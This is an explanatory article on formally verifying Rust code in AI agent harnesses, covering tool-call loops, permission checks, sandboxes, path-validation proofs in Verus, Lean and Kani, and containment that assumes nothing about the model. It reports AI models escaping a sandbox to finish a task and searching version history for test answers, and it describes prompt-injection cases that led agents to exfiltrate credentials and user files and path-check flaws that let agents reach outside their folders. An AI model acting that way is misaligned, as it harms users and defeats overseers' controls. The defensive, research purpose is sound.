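# Formal verification of Rust code for AI agent tools and permission systems

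## What runs around an AI agent, and what would it mean to prove it safe?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise written specification. Researchers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries, and lately to the ordinary code that runs around AI agents. That code reads a model's requests, checks them against rules and carries them out. Much of it is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. The main technique is deductive verification, in which a tool proves that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing checks only the inputs somebody tried.

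Some published proofs cover Rust code that runs in a product. Others cover a simplified mathematical model of such code, or programs in Lean and Dafny, two languages that let people write proofs alongside programs. A theorem about a model applies to the product only if somebody also shows that the product's code matches the model.

### One tool call from start to finish

Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* defines an AI agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal, and adds that running the model does nothing by itself. A language model takes in text and produces text. Files change and money moves only when other software acts on that text. This software is called the agent harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

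Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some notes, and the agent has a tool called `read_file(path)`. The tool takes a path, the written address of a file, and returns the file's contents. It is allowed to read only files inside the folder `/work`.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's message. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool. In the format Codex uses, a request for this tool would look roughly like this:

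```
{"type": "function_call", "name": "read_file",
 "arguments": "{\"path\": \"/work/notes.txt\"}", "call_id": "call_1"}
```

The harness parses the record's text into a tool name and an argument that a program can handle. A policy engine then allows or denies the requested action under a set of rules. Brooker's sample rule lets a refund tool run only when the caller is the refund agent and the amount is below 500. Many harnesses add a third option, asking a person.

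If the answer is yes, a dispatcher runs the tool, usually inside a sandbox, which is a set of operating-system restrictions on the files and network addresses that a process can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's sandbox mode, which determines what commands can technically do, and its separate approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval. By default, commands have no network access and can write only in the current workspace.

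Finally the harness appends the tool's output to the prompt, under the same `call_id`, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single user request can take hundreds of rounds.

### What goes wrong along the way

The request itself may be bad. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 account of what failed in the company's own agents, sorts the causes into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attack from outside. Misbehaviour includes misreading a situation, but also finding unwanted ways to complete a task. Without being asked to, Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

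Prompt injection is the attack peculiar to agents, in which text planted in what a model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the user's instructions and the contents of `notes.txt` end up in the same prompt. Codex labels messages with roles that indicate how much weight each deserves, but nothing outside the model enforces the weighting. The NVIDIA red team's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists malicious code repositories, version histories and agent instruction files among the sources of such text.

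Such text is already on the open web. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. The cases included instructions to steal access keys or delete the user's files. The researchers saw no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Training has made models harder to fool with planted instructions, but it hasn't solved the problem. On the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised the agent in an average of 19.6% of runs. GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3% of the runs under attack, but it often carried out the planted instructions too, so a finished task doesn't show that the agent did nothing else. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) hijacked all seven models they attacked, at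 least some of the time.

An attacker can also go through the user. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine setup but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The model-level defences had nothing to flag because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey.

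Later steps can also fail. Parsing can happen too early. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project, so a command an attacker had put there could run at start-up. The policy decision can be wrong, or the person making it can stop paying attention. Anthropic's users approved about 93% of permission prompts. The dispatcher can start something that has wider effects than the request suggested, because a harness that inspects a shell command doesn't see the programs that the command then launches. Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool, but tools from MCP servers (outside programs that connect to an agent through a shared protocol) have to enforce their own limits.

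And the returned result becomes input. A poisoned file that the agent reads in one round can shape its request in the next.

### What "safe" means for read_file

One safety property is that `read_file` returns a file's contents only if the file is inside `/work` when it is read, whatever path the model supplies and whatever files and folders exist on the machine.

"Whatever path" covers malicious strings such as `/work/../etc/passwd`, where the two dots move up to the parent folder and the path ends at a system file. "Whatever files and folders exist" includes symbolic links, which redirect to another location. A link inside `/work` may lead to a private key somewhere else, and Anthropic's engineers warn that a harness must follow links before it validates the path. "At the moment it reads them" matters because another process could replace a harmless file with such a link after the check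 and before the read.

A tool that refuses every request also satisfies the statement. To make the tool useful, the specification has to add that when the path names a readable file inside `/work`, the tool returns that file's contents. The statement also doesn't limit what the agent does with the contents afterwards.

### Testing and proof

A tool might resolve any `.` and `..` segments in a path, then check whether the result begins with `/work`. It would pass three sensible tests by accepting `/work/notes.txt`, refusing `/etc/passwd`, and refusing `/work/../etc/passwd`, which resolves to `/etc/passwd`. But it would also accept `/workshop/plan.txt`, which is in a different folder whose name starts with the same letters.

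NVD's *CVE-2025-54794*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes this bug in versions of Claude Code, where matching prefixes in this way let the agent reach files outside its working folder. An attacker needed a sibling folder with a matching name and a way to get untrusted text into the model's context (a prompt injection). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), the record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as high severity.

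More tests might have caught it, but they could not have covered every case. A 64-character alphabet allows 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶, paths of just twenty characters, and a machine trying a billion a second would need some 10¹⁹ years to test them all. Each path can also behave differently depending on the links and folders on the disk.

A proof covers all paths at once. A fully resolved path can be written as a list of names from the top of the disk down, n₁, n₂, …, nₖ, so that `/work/notes.txt` becomes the list "work", "notes.txt". A file lies inside `/work` exactly when n₁ = "work" and k ≥ 2. To prove the programmer's check correct, one would assume that the text begins with `/work` and try to derive n₁ = "work". This fails because the first name could be longer, and "workshop" is a counterexample. If the check instead compares whole names and allows a read only if n₁ = "work" and k ≥ 2, the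 conclusion follows immediately for paths of any length. Most of the work in a real proof is showing that the code that resolves paths produces the right list.

Attack exercises, in which skilled people try to break a system, have the same limit as tests. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, observed that their results depend heavily on who is on the team. If the team finds nothing, "the security state of the system is unknown". Kurakin and colleagues found a similar dependence on the attacker when testing AI models. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, withstood all 100 scenarios when three weaker models attacked it with up to 150 tries per scenario. A stronger attacker broke 13 of them with the same allowance and 34 with the full allowance of 320 tries.

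### What a proof is relative to

A specification is a statement in logic of what a program must do or must never do. A proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so a verified program can still allow harm that the specification doesn't rule out.

Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, sent all network traffic through a proxy that allowed only approved destinations, including the Anthropic service that Cowork needs to run. An attacker planted a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload, as designed, because the address was approved. No formal proof was involved, but a correct proof that traffic goes only to approved destinations would not have prevented the upload. The proxy now passes a request to that service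 only if it carries the session's own token.

The guarantee also depends on the trusted base, which is everything the proof does not cover that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For `read_file`, this normally includes the operating system that opens the file, the compiler that turns source code into machine code, the verifier and the hardware. In his 1972 report, Anderson wanted builders either to certify that compilers were free of trapdoors or to check their output independently, but he assumed that the hardware worked.

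A complete claim is therefore that the program meets a given specification for every input if the trusted base behaves as assumed. Two tools labeled "verified" may offer quite different protection. If one proof assumes that no other process touches the disk between the check and the read, and the other doesn't, only the second covers a link swapped in that interval.

### The reference monitor

Anderson's report also supplies a standard for judging access checks. It describes a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of authorised uses. To count as secure, the monitor must be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

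The check must always be invoked, a requirement later writers call complete mediation, because any program that may skip it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to be analysed too. An agent with both `read_file` and a shell tool fails this requirement unless something else confines the shell, since `cat /etc/passwd` reads a file without going through the check in `read_file`.

A check is tamper-proof if whatever it restrains cannot alter it. For agents, this protection has to cover the rule files as well as the code. NVIDIA's red team wants harnesses to block an agent from changing its own configuration, wherever the file is stored, and to offer the user no option to approve such a change.

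Anderson rejected a commercial operating system of the day partly because of its size, between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. By that measure a language model is too large to serve as the monitor, however well it behaves. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a trained classifier approves commands. Anthropic reports that about 17% of overeager actions get past the classifier and recommends it as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one. A policy engine with a compact rule language has a better chance of qualifying as the monitor.

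Anderson asked that a system be certified only after a proof that its model is secure and a demonstration that its implementation corresponds to the model. The same distinction between model and implementation separates proofs about models of Rust code from proofs about the code itself.

### Why Rust, and what it leaves open

Rust gives each piece of data a single owner. Other code can borrow the data, but only with many readers or one writer at a time. The compiler rejects ordinary programs that break these rules. This prevents whole families of errors, such as using memory after the program has released it, which attackers have long exploited to take over programs. A monitor with such an error is not tamper-proof. The exception is unsafe code, where the compiler no longer guarantees memory safety.

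OpenAI's *Codex CLI* documentation says the command-line version of Codex is open source and built in Rust "for speed and efficiency". AWS has released Trusted Remote Execution, or Rex, which runs scripts that an agent writes. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* explains that the scripts are written in a small language with no built-in access to the operating system, so they can open a file or make a network call only through Rex's own Rust functions. Rex checks each such operation against a policy written in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules, before the system call runs. Where possible, it also keeps a file open instead of looking up the path again, which makes it harder to redirect an operation by swapping a link.

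None of this ensures that an access decision is correct. The faulty prefix check would compile in Rust without errors. Codex itself had a worse fault. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532* entry, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat a working folder named by the model as the area where the sandbox permits writing, so the model could change its own sandbox boundary. The mistake was in the configuration logic, which Rust's ownership rules don't check. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-59532* entry says version 0.39.0 fixed it by basing the boundary on the folder where the user started the session. A verifier would have caught the error only if someone had specified that the model's output must never influence the boundary.

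## How does a verifier prove something about a Rust program?

A deductive verifier turns a program and its specification into logical formulas, then proves the formulas. Rust programmers have two main ways to do this. With Verus (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023), they write the specification in the Rust file, and an SMT solver, a program that automatically checks whether any values make a formula true, does most of the proving. Aeneas and hax instead translate the Rust code into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. The programmer writes the proof there, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step.

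### Contracts beside the code

Suppose an agent may spend money up to a limit, and the harness keeps a running total. In Verus, the function that adds a new charge could look like this:

```rust
fn charge(spent: u32, cost: u32, limit: u32) -> (total: u32)
    requires
        spent + cost <= limit,
    ensures
        total == spent + cost,
        total <= limit,
{
    spent + cost
}
```

The body is ordinary Rust. The `requires` clause is a precondition, which every caller must satisfy. The `ensures` clauses are postconditions, which the function guarantees when it returns. The type `u32` holds whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295. Inside a specification, the plus sign adds mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, so the sum in the precondition is correct even when it is too large for a `u32`.

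According to the Verus guide, Verus checks each function separately. When it checks `charge`, it assumes the precondition and nothing else about the caller. When it checks a caller, it uses the contract of `charge` and ignores the body. It would reject a call to `charge(400, 200, 500)`, since 600 is over the limit. Without the postconditions, it would also reject a caller that asserts `charge(400, 50, 500) == 450`, although the compiled program would return 450. Checking functions separately keeps each proof small but requires a contract for nearly every function.

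The compiled program contains none of these clauses. Verus distinguishes executable code, which becomes machine code, from specification code, which consists of mathematical functions, and proof code, which contains arguments that help the solver. It erases specifications and proofs before compilation, so verification adds no run-time overhead and no run-time protection. If unverified Rust code calls `charge(400, 200, 500)`, the function returns 600. A function that takes its arguments straight from a language model should therefore have no precondition, because no proof can show that the model will satisfy one.

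A loop may run any number of times, so a verifier cannot check each pass individually. The programmer instead supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before each pass. Verus checks that the invariant holds when the loop begins, that one pass through the body preserves it, and that it implies what the rest of the function needs once the loop stops. By induction, the invariant then holds for any number of passes. The invariant has to repeat any fact from the precondition that the loop depends on, because Verus checks the loop separately from the rest of the function.

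### A question for the solver

Verus turns a function's variables into unknowns and its statements into equations. For `charge`, one thing to prove is that the sum fits into a `u32`. Verus negates that claim and asks Z3, its SMT solver, for values that satisfy all of these lines:

```
0 ≤ spent, cost, limit ≤ 4,294,967,295
spent + cost ≤ limit
spent + cost > 4,294,967,295
```

Any solution would be an input that satisfies the precondition and still overflows. None exists, because the first two lines cap the sum at 4,294,967,295 and the last requires it to be larger. Z3 returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), and Verus accepts this result as the proof. The proof covers every input because Z3 reasons about the inequalities instead of trying numbers one at a time. Without the precondition, the middle line disappears, and 3 billion for both `spent` and `cost` is a solution. Verus then reports a possible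 overflow.

The postconditions produce similar queries. When a function changes a variable, Verus gives the new value a new name so that the old and new values can appear in the same formula. When a function calls another, Verus must prove the called function's precondition, and the solver may then assume its postcondition.

Z3 can also fail to reach an answer, so an error from Verus means only that it found no proof. The code may be wrong, or the solver may need help. For example, SMT solvers usually cannot prove things by induction. To show that a Fibonacci function never overflows, Lattuada and colleagues had to write a short recursive proof function showing that the sequence never decreases.

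Statements about "every i" cause another problem, because Z3 applies them only where it finds an expression that matches a pattern called a trigger. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) reports an example from verifying a doubly linked list, in which each item points to both of its neighbours. With a badly chosen trigger, Z3 could not use a true invariant.

A programmer who gets stuck can write `assume`, which makes Verus accept a claim without proof. After `assume(false)`, it will accept that 2 + 2 = 5. Antoneac and colleagues' most complete version of the list, which they produced with Claude, passed with no errors but still contained 11 assumptions, down from 75. Another marker, `external_body`, makes Verus use a function's contract and ignore its body. Programmers need it for code that reads files or prints to the screen, which the proof then doesn't cover.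 To know what a "verified" Verus program guarantees, a reader has to search it for both markers.

A solver's "unsat" answer, which means that no counterexample exists, is hard to check. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that anyone can test a counterexample by plugging in the numbers, but "unsat" gives them nothing to test. Verus also translates the program through two intermediate languages before sending a query to Z3. The guarantee therefore depends on the translator and the solver, which are both large programs that can have bugs.

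### What the ownership rules save

Much of the work of verifying C code is reasoning about memory. Suppose a policy engine holds a list of rules and writes an entry to a log. In C, the program accesses both through pointers, and two pointers may refer to the same memory. Before a verifier can conclude that the write left the rules unchanged, it has to prove that the rules and the log do not overlap in memory, and it has to do this again for every later write.

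In Rust, the function would borrow the log for writing (`&mut`) and the rules for reading (`&`, a shared reference). The compiler would then rule out any overlap between them. Verus represents the rules as one fixed value and the log as two, its contents before and after the call, so the formulas need not mention memory. Lattuada and colleagues chose not to recheck the compiler's ownership analysis, so that analysis is part of the trusted base.

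Rust's borrowing rules help less when data is stored together in one structure. If the permission rules and the log are fields of a single record, and a function takes `&mut` access to the whole record, Verus assumes the function may have changed both. The function's contract has to state that the permission rules stay the same. Antoneac and colleagues list this among the main difficulties of working with Verus, though developers of a permission system would want to prove anyway that logging an action never changes the rules.

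Some code cannot follow the ownership rules, because it uses raw pointers or lets several threads change the same data. Verus offers replacements for the unsafe operations. To read through a pointer, the code must supply a permission for that pointer, a value that exists only during verification but still follows Rust's ownership rules. Freeing the memory uses up the permission, so Verus rejects any later read. Threads can share a permission by storing it together with an invariant, and a thread may take it out only during one indivisible operation. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) gives these proof-only types a semantic foundation. These types are laborious to use, and Antoneac and colleagues still describe the support for raw-pointer code as incomplete.

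### Proving the check in read_file

The check that failed in Claude Code, which compared the beginnings of paths, has turned up in another agent tool. The Filesystem MCP server, which gives a model access to chosen folders, tested paths with a `.startsWith` comparison, as Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* describes. The server is not a Rust program. OSV's *Model Context Protocol Servers Vulnerable to Path Validation Bypass* (2025) advises users to upgrade to version 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01. In Rust the same mistake takes one line:

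```rust
fn allowed(path: &str) -> bool {
    path.starts_with("/work")
}
```

This function accepts `/workshop/x`. Because it does not resolve the path first, it also accepts `/work/../etc/passwd`.

Verus has no reason to object until somebody writes down what "inside `/work`" means. The earlier definition, that the first name is "work" and at least one more follows, applies only to a resolved path. The specification therefore takes a path as a list of parts, each either a name or `..` (written `Up`), and resolves it first:

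```rust
enum Part { Name(String), Up }

spec fn resolve(p: Seq<Part>) -> Seq<Seq<char>>
    decreases p.len(),
{
    if p.len() == 0 {
        Seq::empty()
    } else {
        let before = resolve(p.drop_last());
        match p.last() {
            Part::Name(n) => before.push(n@),
            Part::Up => if before.len() == 0 { before }
                        else { before.drop_last() },
        }
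    }
}

spec fn inside_work(p: Seq<Part>) -> bool {
    resolve(p).len() >= 2 && resolve(p)[0] == "work"@
}
```

`Seq` is a mathematical sequence, and `n@` is the sequence of characters in `n`. The function `resolve` first resolves everything except the last part of the path. If the last part is a name, `resolve` adds it to the result. If the last part is `Up`, `resolve` removes the most recent name, or does nothing at the root directory. For example, `/work/../etc/passwd` resolves to "etc", "passwd", because `..` removes "work". `inside_work` is false for this path because the first name is "etc".

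The `decreases` line shows that the recursion ends. Verus requires this for specifications, because a definition such as f(n) = f(n) + 1 would let a programmer prove that 0 equals 1.

Let `split` be a specification function that cuts an absolute path at its slashes and drops empty pieces and single dots. We can now give the one-line function the postcondition that its answer equals `inside_work(split(path@))`. Verus would have to prove that a path starts with the characters `/work` exactly when its resolved form lies inside the folder. This is false in both directions. `/workshop/x` is again a counterexample, because it starts with `/work` but lies outside the folder. The path `/./work/notes.txt` lies inside the folder, but the function refuses it.

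A tempting repair compares whole names. The helper `is_work` compares one name with the text "work":

```rust
#[verifier::external_body]
fn is_work(n: &String) -> (b: bool)
    ensures b == (n@ == "work"@),
{
    n == "work"
}

fn allowed(parts: &Vec<Part>) -> (ok: bool)
    ensures ok == inside_work(parts@),
{
    parts.len() >= 2 && match &parts[0] {
        Part::Name(n) => is_work(n),
        Part::Up => false,
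    }
}
```

This refuses `/workshop/x`, but the postcondition still fails. On the parts "work", `Up`, "etc", "passwd" the function returns true, because there are at least two parts and the first is "work", while `inside_work` is false. A correct version has to take account of every `Up`. It doesn't need to build the resolved path. It can keep the number of names left so far and whether the first of them is "work":

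```rust
fn allowed(parts: &Vec<Part>) -> (ok: bool)
    ensures ok == inside_work(parts@),
{
    let mut depth: usize = 0;
    let mut first_is_work = false;
    let mut i: usize = 0;
    while i < parts.len()
        invariant
            depth <= i <= parts.len(),
            depth == resolve(parts@.take(i as int)).len(),
            depth > 0 ==> first_is_work ==
                (resolve(parts@.take(i as int))[0] == "work"@),
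        decreases parts.len() - i,
    {
        assert(parts@.take(i + 1).drop_last() =~= parts@.take(i as int));
        match &parts[i] {
            Part::Name(n) => {
                if depth == 0 { first_is_work = is_work(n); }
                depth = depth + 1;
            }
            Part::Up => { if depth > 0 { depth = depth - 1; } }
        }
        i = i + 1;
    }
    assert(parts@.take(i as int) =~= parts@);
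    depth >= 2 && first_is_work
}
```

`parts@.take(i)` means the first `i` parts, so the invariant links the two variables to the resolved form of the parts read so far. Before the first pass, the loop has read nothing, the resolved form is empty and `depth` is 0, so the invariant holds.

Each pass through the loop has two cases. If the next part is a name, the resolved form gains a name at the end and `depth` rises by one. The first name changes only if the resolved form was empty, which is exactly when the code calls `is_work`. If the next part is `Up`, the resolved form loses its final name and `depth` falls by one. If the resolved form is already empty, neither changes. Any first name that remains is the same as before. When the loop stops, `i` equals the number of parts, so the invariant describes the whole path, and the last line means the same as the definition of `inside_work`.

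The `assert` lines are hints for the solver. The first states that removing the last of the first `i + 1` parts leaves the first `i` parts, which the solver may not work out on its own. Verus also has to prove that `parts[i]` never reads past the end of the list and that `depth + 1` never overflows. The latter follows from `depth <= i`.

The function has no precondition, so the theorem covers every list of parts, however long. Because the postcondition is an equality, a function that refused every request would fail it too. The loop's `decreases` clause shows that the loop ends. Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* calls this termination check a lint for executable code, since the check assumes that every function the loop calls also returns. A permission check that never returned would not let a bad request through, but it would hang the agent.

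The theorem is about `parts`, but the model sends text, which must first be converted. Rust's library function `Path::components` does some of the conversion. According to Rust's documentation, it drops repeated slashes and any `.` that isn't at the start, but keeps `..` as a component. The code that turns components into `Part` values needs either a contract and a proof or a place in the trusted base. The trusted base already includes the body of `is_work` and string comparison from Verus's standard library. Docs.rs' *vstd 0.0.0-2026-04-20-1748* (2026) shows the `external_body` marker on the function that compares two strings.

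The specification also simplifies path handling by resolving `..` from the names alone, which gives the right folder only if nothing on the path is a symbolic link.

### Translating Rust into a proof assistant

Aeneas leaves the Rust file as it is. A companion tool, Charon, extracts a simplified form of the program from inside the Rust compiler, and Aeneas translates that into a pure function, which computes a result from its arguments and changes nothing else. This works because the ownership rules already settle which code can change which data. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, describe the process for Lean. In their notation, `charge` would become roughly this:

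```lean
def charge (spent cost limit : U32) : Result U32 :=
  spent + cost
```

The result type has changed from a number to a `Result` because the addition can overflow. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) lists the three forms of a `Result`: `ok` with a value, `fail` for a panic (an error that stops a Rust program), and `div` for a function that never returns. If a step in a longer function fails, the function returns that failure. A function that changes data through a `&mut` reference becomes one that returns the changed data, and a loop becomes a recursive function.

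The specification is a separate theorem about the translated function:

```lean
theorem charge_spec (spent cost limit : U32)
    (h : spent.val + cost.val ≤ limit.val) :
    ∃ total, charge spent cost limit = ok total ∧
      total.val = spent.val + cost.val ∧ total.val ≤ limit.val
```

Here `.val` is the mathematical value of a machine integer, and `h` serves as the precondition. The theorem states that the function returns `ok` with the right total, so the function cannot panic or loop forever.

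A theorem can also fail to rule out panics. Klaus and colleagues present two such theorems about a function in Plonky3, a cryptographic toolkit. Both assume that the function returned `ok` and bound its result, so they would hold even if the function always panicked. A theorem of this form about an access check would rule out wrongly granted access, but not a malicious path that crashes the tool.

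Ho and colleagues used this method on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. They proved that 16,700 lines of Rust are functionally correct and never panic, including the deployed code for two standard algorithms, SHA-3 and ML-KEM. The Lean code ran to 237,000 lines. AI agents wrote most of the proofs, which Lean's kernel then checked. One small example replaces a slow division by 3,329 with two multiplications, a shift and a subtraction. The theorem states that for any input below 6,658 the result is the true remainder. Its two-line proof expands the function's definition, then runs tactics (programs that search for proof steps) on the arithmetic.

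hax starts from an earlier form of the program inside the compiler, closer to the source text, and uses annotations that the programmer adds to the Rust code. It can produce Lean, Rocq or F*, a language built for verification. Klaus and colleagues describe its F* output as more mature than its Lean output. They also cite an independent analysis that found differences between some hax translations and what Rust does, and they kept to simple functions with bounded loops, where they considered the translation reliable.

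Neither tool accepts all of Rust. Aeneas has limited support for unsafe code and does not support raw pointers, threads, or data that can change behind a shared reference. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains that when production code used features the tools could not translate, the company where Klaus and colleagues work rewrote the code's mathematical core as a separate, simpler Rust program and verified that instead. The proof covers only the simpler program, so applying it to the product relies on the engineers' judgement that the two are equivalent. The company lists access-control predicates among the code best suited to this approach. The verified `allowed` is such a predicate because it takes data, returns yes or no, and reads or changes nothing else, though in Lean its string comparison would still need a definition or an axiom.

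### Checking up to a bound

Kani works differently from both routes. It is a bounded model checker, meaning that it explores every run of a program up to a fixed number of loop passes. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, explain how a programmer writes a harness, which resembles a unit test with unknowns in place of sample values:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn total_stays_within_limit() {
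    let (spent, cost, limit): (u32, u32, u32) = kani::any();
    kani::assume(spent as u64 + cost as u64 <= limit as u64);
    assert!(charge(spent, cost, limit) <= limit);
}
```

`kani::any()` stands for every possible value. Kani copies each loop body as many times as the bound allows, turns the result into one formula and searches for a run that breaks an assertion, overflows or panics. Because `charge` has no loops, this harness covers all 2⁹⁶ combinations of inputs, and the programmer writes no proof.

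Loops are difficult for this method. If a loop could run past the bound, Kani reports an inconclusive result. Delmas and colleagues tried it on a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. A bound of 94 passes is enough for any input, but the formula was so large that the check had not finished after an hour. They then gave Kani a loop invariant, much like the ones in Verus, and the check took 0.54 seconds and no longer depended on the size of the numbers. However, the solver could not derive that the result divides both inputs, so they settled for the weaker postcondition that the result is greater than zero.

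A published Kani harness for paths shows what a bound means in practice. It is part of *strict-path 0.2.2* (Docs.rs), a Rust library that keeps untrusted paths inside a chosen folder. The harness checks every list of exactly eight parts, each of one of five kinds, to confirm that no `..` or jump to the top of the disk survives resolution. That makes 390,625 lists. The check also covers shorter lists, because single dots can pad them to eight, but not longer ones. The parts carry no names, so the harness could not detect a confusion between "work" and "workshop". According to the library's source, the harness tests a stand-in for the real code, and the end-to-end guarantee is left to ordinary tests.

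Within its bound, Kani finds errors that random testing misses. In Amazon's network library s2n-quic, Kani took 20 seconds to find a faulty calculation that more than 16 million random test runs had missed. In Cedar, the policy language that Amazon's Rex uses, Kani found that a string search could panic when the search text contained a multibyte character. Cedar's developers were already comparing its answers with those of a formal model on random inputs, but this had missed the fault.

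### How the tools compare

Like Verus, three more deductive tools put specifications inside the Rust file. Creusot translates the program for Why3, a platform that can pass the same question to several solvers. Creusot describes a mutable reference by its present value and the value it will have when the borrow ends. Prusti handles mainly safe Rust and builds on Viper, a verification system in which code needs explicit permission to touch each piece of memory. Flux adds conditions to Rust's types, so a type can mean "a number smaller than the length of this list", and it infers most loop invariants itself.

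*Corten* (Farka, Abate and colleagues, 2026) compares most of these tools and is the main source for the table. Every tool in the table also depends on parts of the Rust compiler.

| Tool | What it proves | What is automatic | Unsafe code and threads | What else must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus | Contracts, for all inputs | Most proof steps; people write invariants and lemmas | Both, through permissions | Verus's translation, Z3, assumed contracts |
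| Creusot | Contracts, for all inputs | Most proof steps; people write some invariants | Mainly safe code | Its translation, Why3, the solvers |
| Prusti | Contracts, for all inputs | Most proof steps; people write some invariants | Mainly safe code, no threads | Its translation, Viper, Z3 |
| Flux | Conditions attached to types | Nearly everything, including most invariants | Safe code | Flux, Z3 |
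| Aeneas | Any theorem about the translated function | The translation; people or AI write the proofs | No raw pointers or threads | Charon, Aeneas, the proof assistant's kernel, library axioms |
| hax | Any theorem about the translated function | The translation; people or AI write the proofs | Safe code | hax's translation, the prover, library axioms |
| Kani | Assertions and absence of panics, up to a bound; beyond it with contracts | Everything after the harness | Unsafe code, no threads | Kani's translation, its checking engine, the harness's assumptions |

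For a function like `allowed`, which reads one list and returns an answer, any of these verifiers is a plausible choice, and the effort the proof takes matters more than the verifier's coverage. A harness that runs several agent tools at once is harder to verify, because one thread may change its approval records and spending totals while another reads them. Of the verifiers in the table, Verus has the clearest support for proofs about that situation. Even Kani's treatment of unsafe code has a gap, since it does not model Rust's rules about which pointers may refer to the same memory. Delmas and colleagues count this gap and calls into code written in other languages as Kani's two most significant limits in practice.

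Low-effort verification matters a lot when code changes often. In a public campaign to verify Rust's standard library, Delmas and colleagues report 16,748 Kani harnesses that run on every code change and finish in 69 minutes. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) lists Kani and Flux among the four tools the campaign supports, with Verus and Creusot still under review. However, *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* (2025) reports that Flux had not solved any of the campaign's challenges as of October 2025.

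Farka and colleagues want to remove the solver and most of the translation from the trusted base. Their tool, Corten, defines the meaning of Rust programs inside the proof assistant Rocq and derives each proof from that definition, so Rocq's kernel checks the whole argument. So far, they have used it to prove memory safety for the allocation and deallocation functions of a roughly 300-line memory allocator. Their proofs that Corten's rules agree with the underlying model of execution cover literals, operators and simple statements, but not yet loops, function calls or references.

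## How can a proof hold whatever the model does?

A verifier can prove a theorem about `allowed` because the function has a body to analyse. The language model has no comparable code, since its behaviour comes from training and nobody can specify in advance what it will return for a given prompt. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) therefore assume nothing about the model. Their proof treats it as a function with no body that may return any value of its return type. Verification researchers call this havoc.

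A theorem proved under this unconstrained model assumption covers a well-trained model, a badly trained one and one following instructions planted by an attacker, because each can only return some value of that type. Moon and Varshney compare the approach to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails. One precedent is the machine-checked "Counterfactual Oracle Box", an x86 machine-code container for a question-answering AI, which Kumar's *Verification & Containment* (2019) lists among the results of 2018.

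The alternative is to predict what the agent will do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows why no method can do that for every agent. Given an algorithm that labels any agent safe or unsafe, one can build an agent that runs the algorithm on its own description and does the opposite of the verdict, so the algorithm is wrong about that agent. Real agents have limited memory and time, which makes the question answerable in principle. But a verifier that only observes an agent's choices may have to try every context the agent could be in. With a memory of 100 entries, each taking one of two values, that is more than 10³⁰ contexts. These are worst cases and don't show that any particular model is unpredictable.

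### The model call in Verus

The agent below can either read a file or give its final answer. Its harness uses `allowed` and `inside_work` from the path example:

```rust
enum Action {
    ReadFile(Vec<Part>),
    Finish(String),
}

#[verifier::external_body]
fn ask_model(context: &String) -> (action: Action) {
    parse_reply(send_to_model(context))
}

#[verifier::external_body]
fn open_and_read(path: &Vec<Part>) -> (text: String)
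    requires inside_work(path@),
{
    read_from_disk(path)
}

fn one_round(context: &String) -> Option<String> {
    match ask_model(context) {
        Action::ReadFile(path) => {
            if allowed(&path) { Some(open_and_read(&path)) } else { None }
        }
        Action::Finish(answer) => Some(answer),
    }
}
```

The functions `send_to_model`, `parse_reply` and `read_from_disk` stand for ordinary unverified code. Since `ask_model` is an `external_body` function with no `ensures` clause, the proof can use only the fact that the result is an `Action`. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* warns that a wrong contract on such a function can subvert Verus' guarantees. Leaving out the `ensures` clause avoids that danger. The verifier Flux also assumes only the result's type by default. In an example in Flux's *Extern Specifications*, a function with only its ordinary Rust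 type may return any value of its return type.

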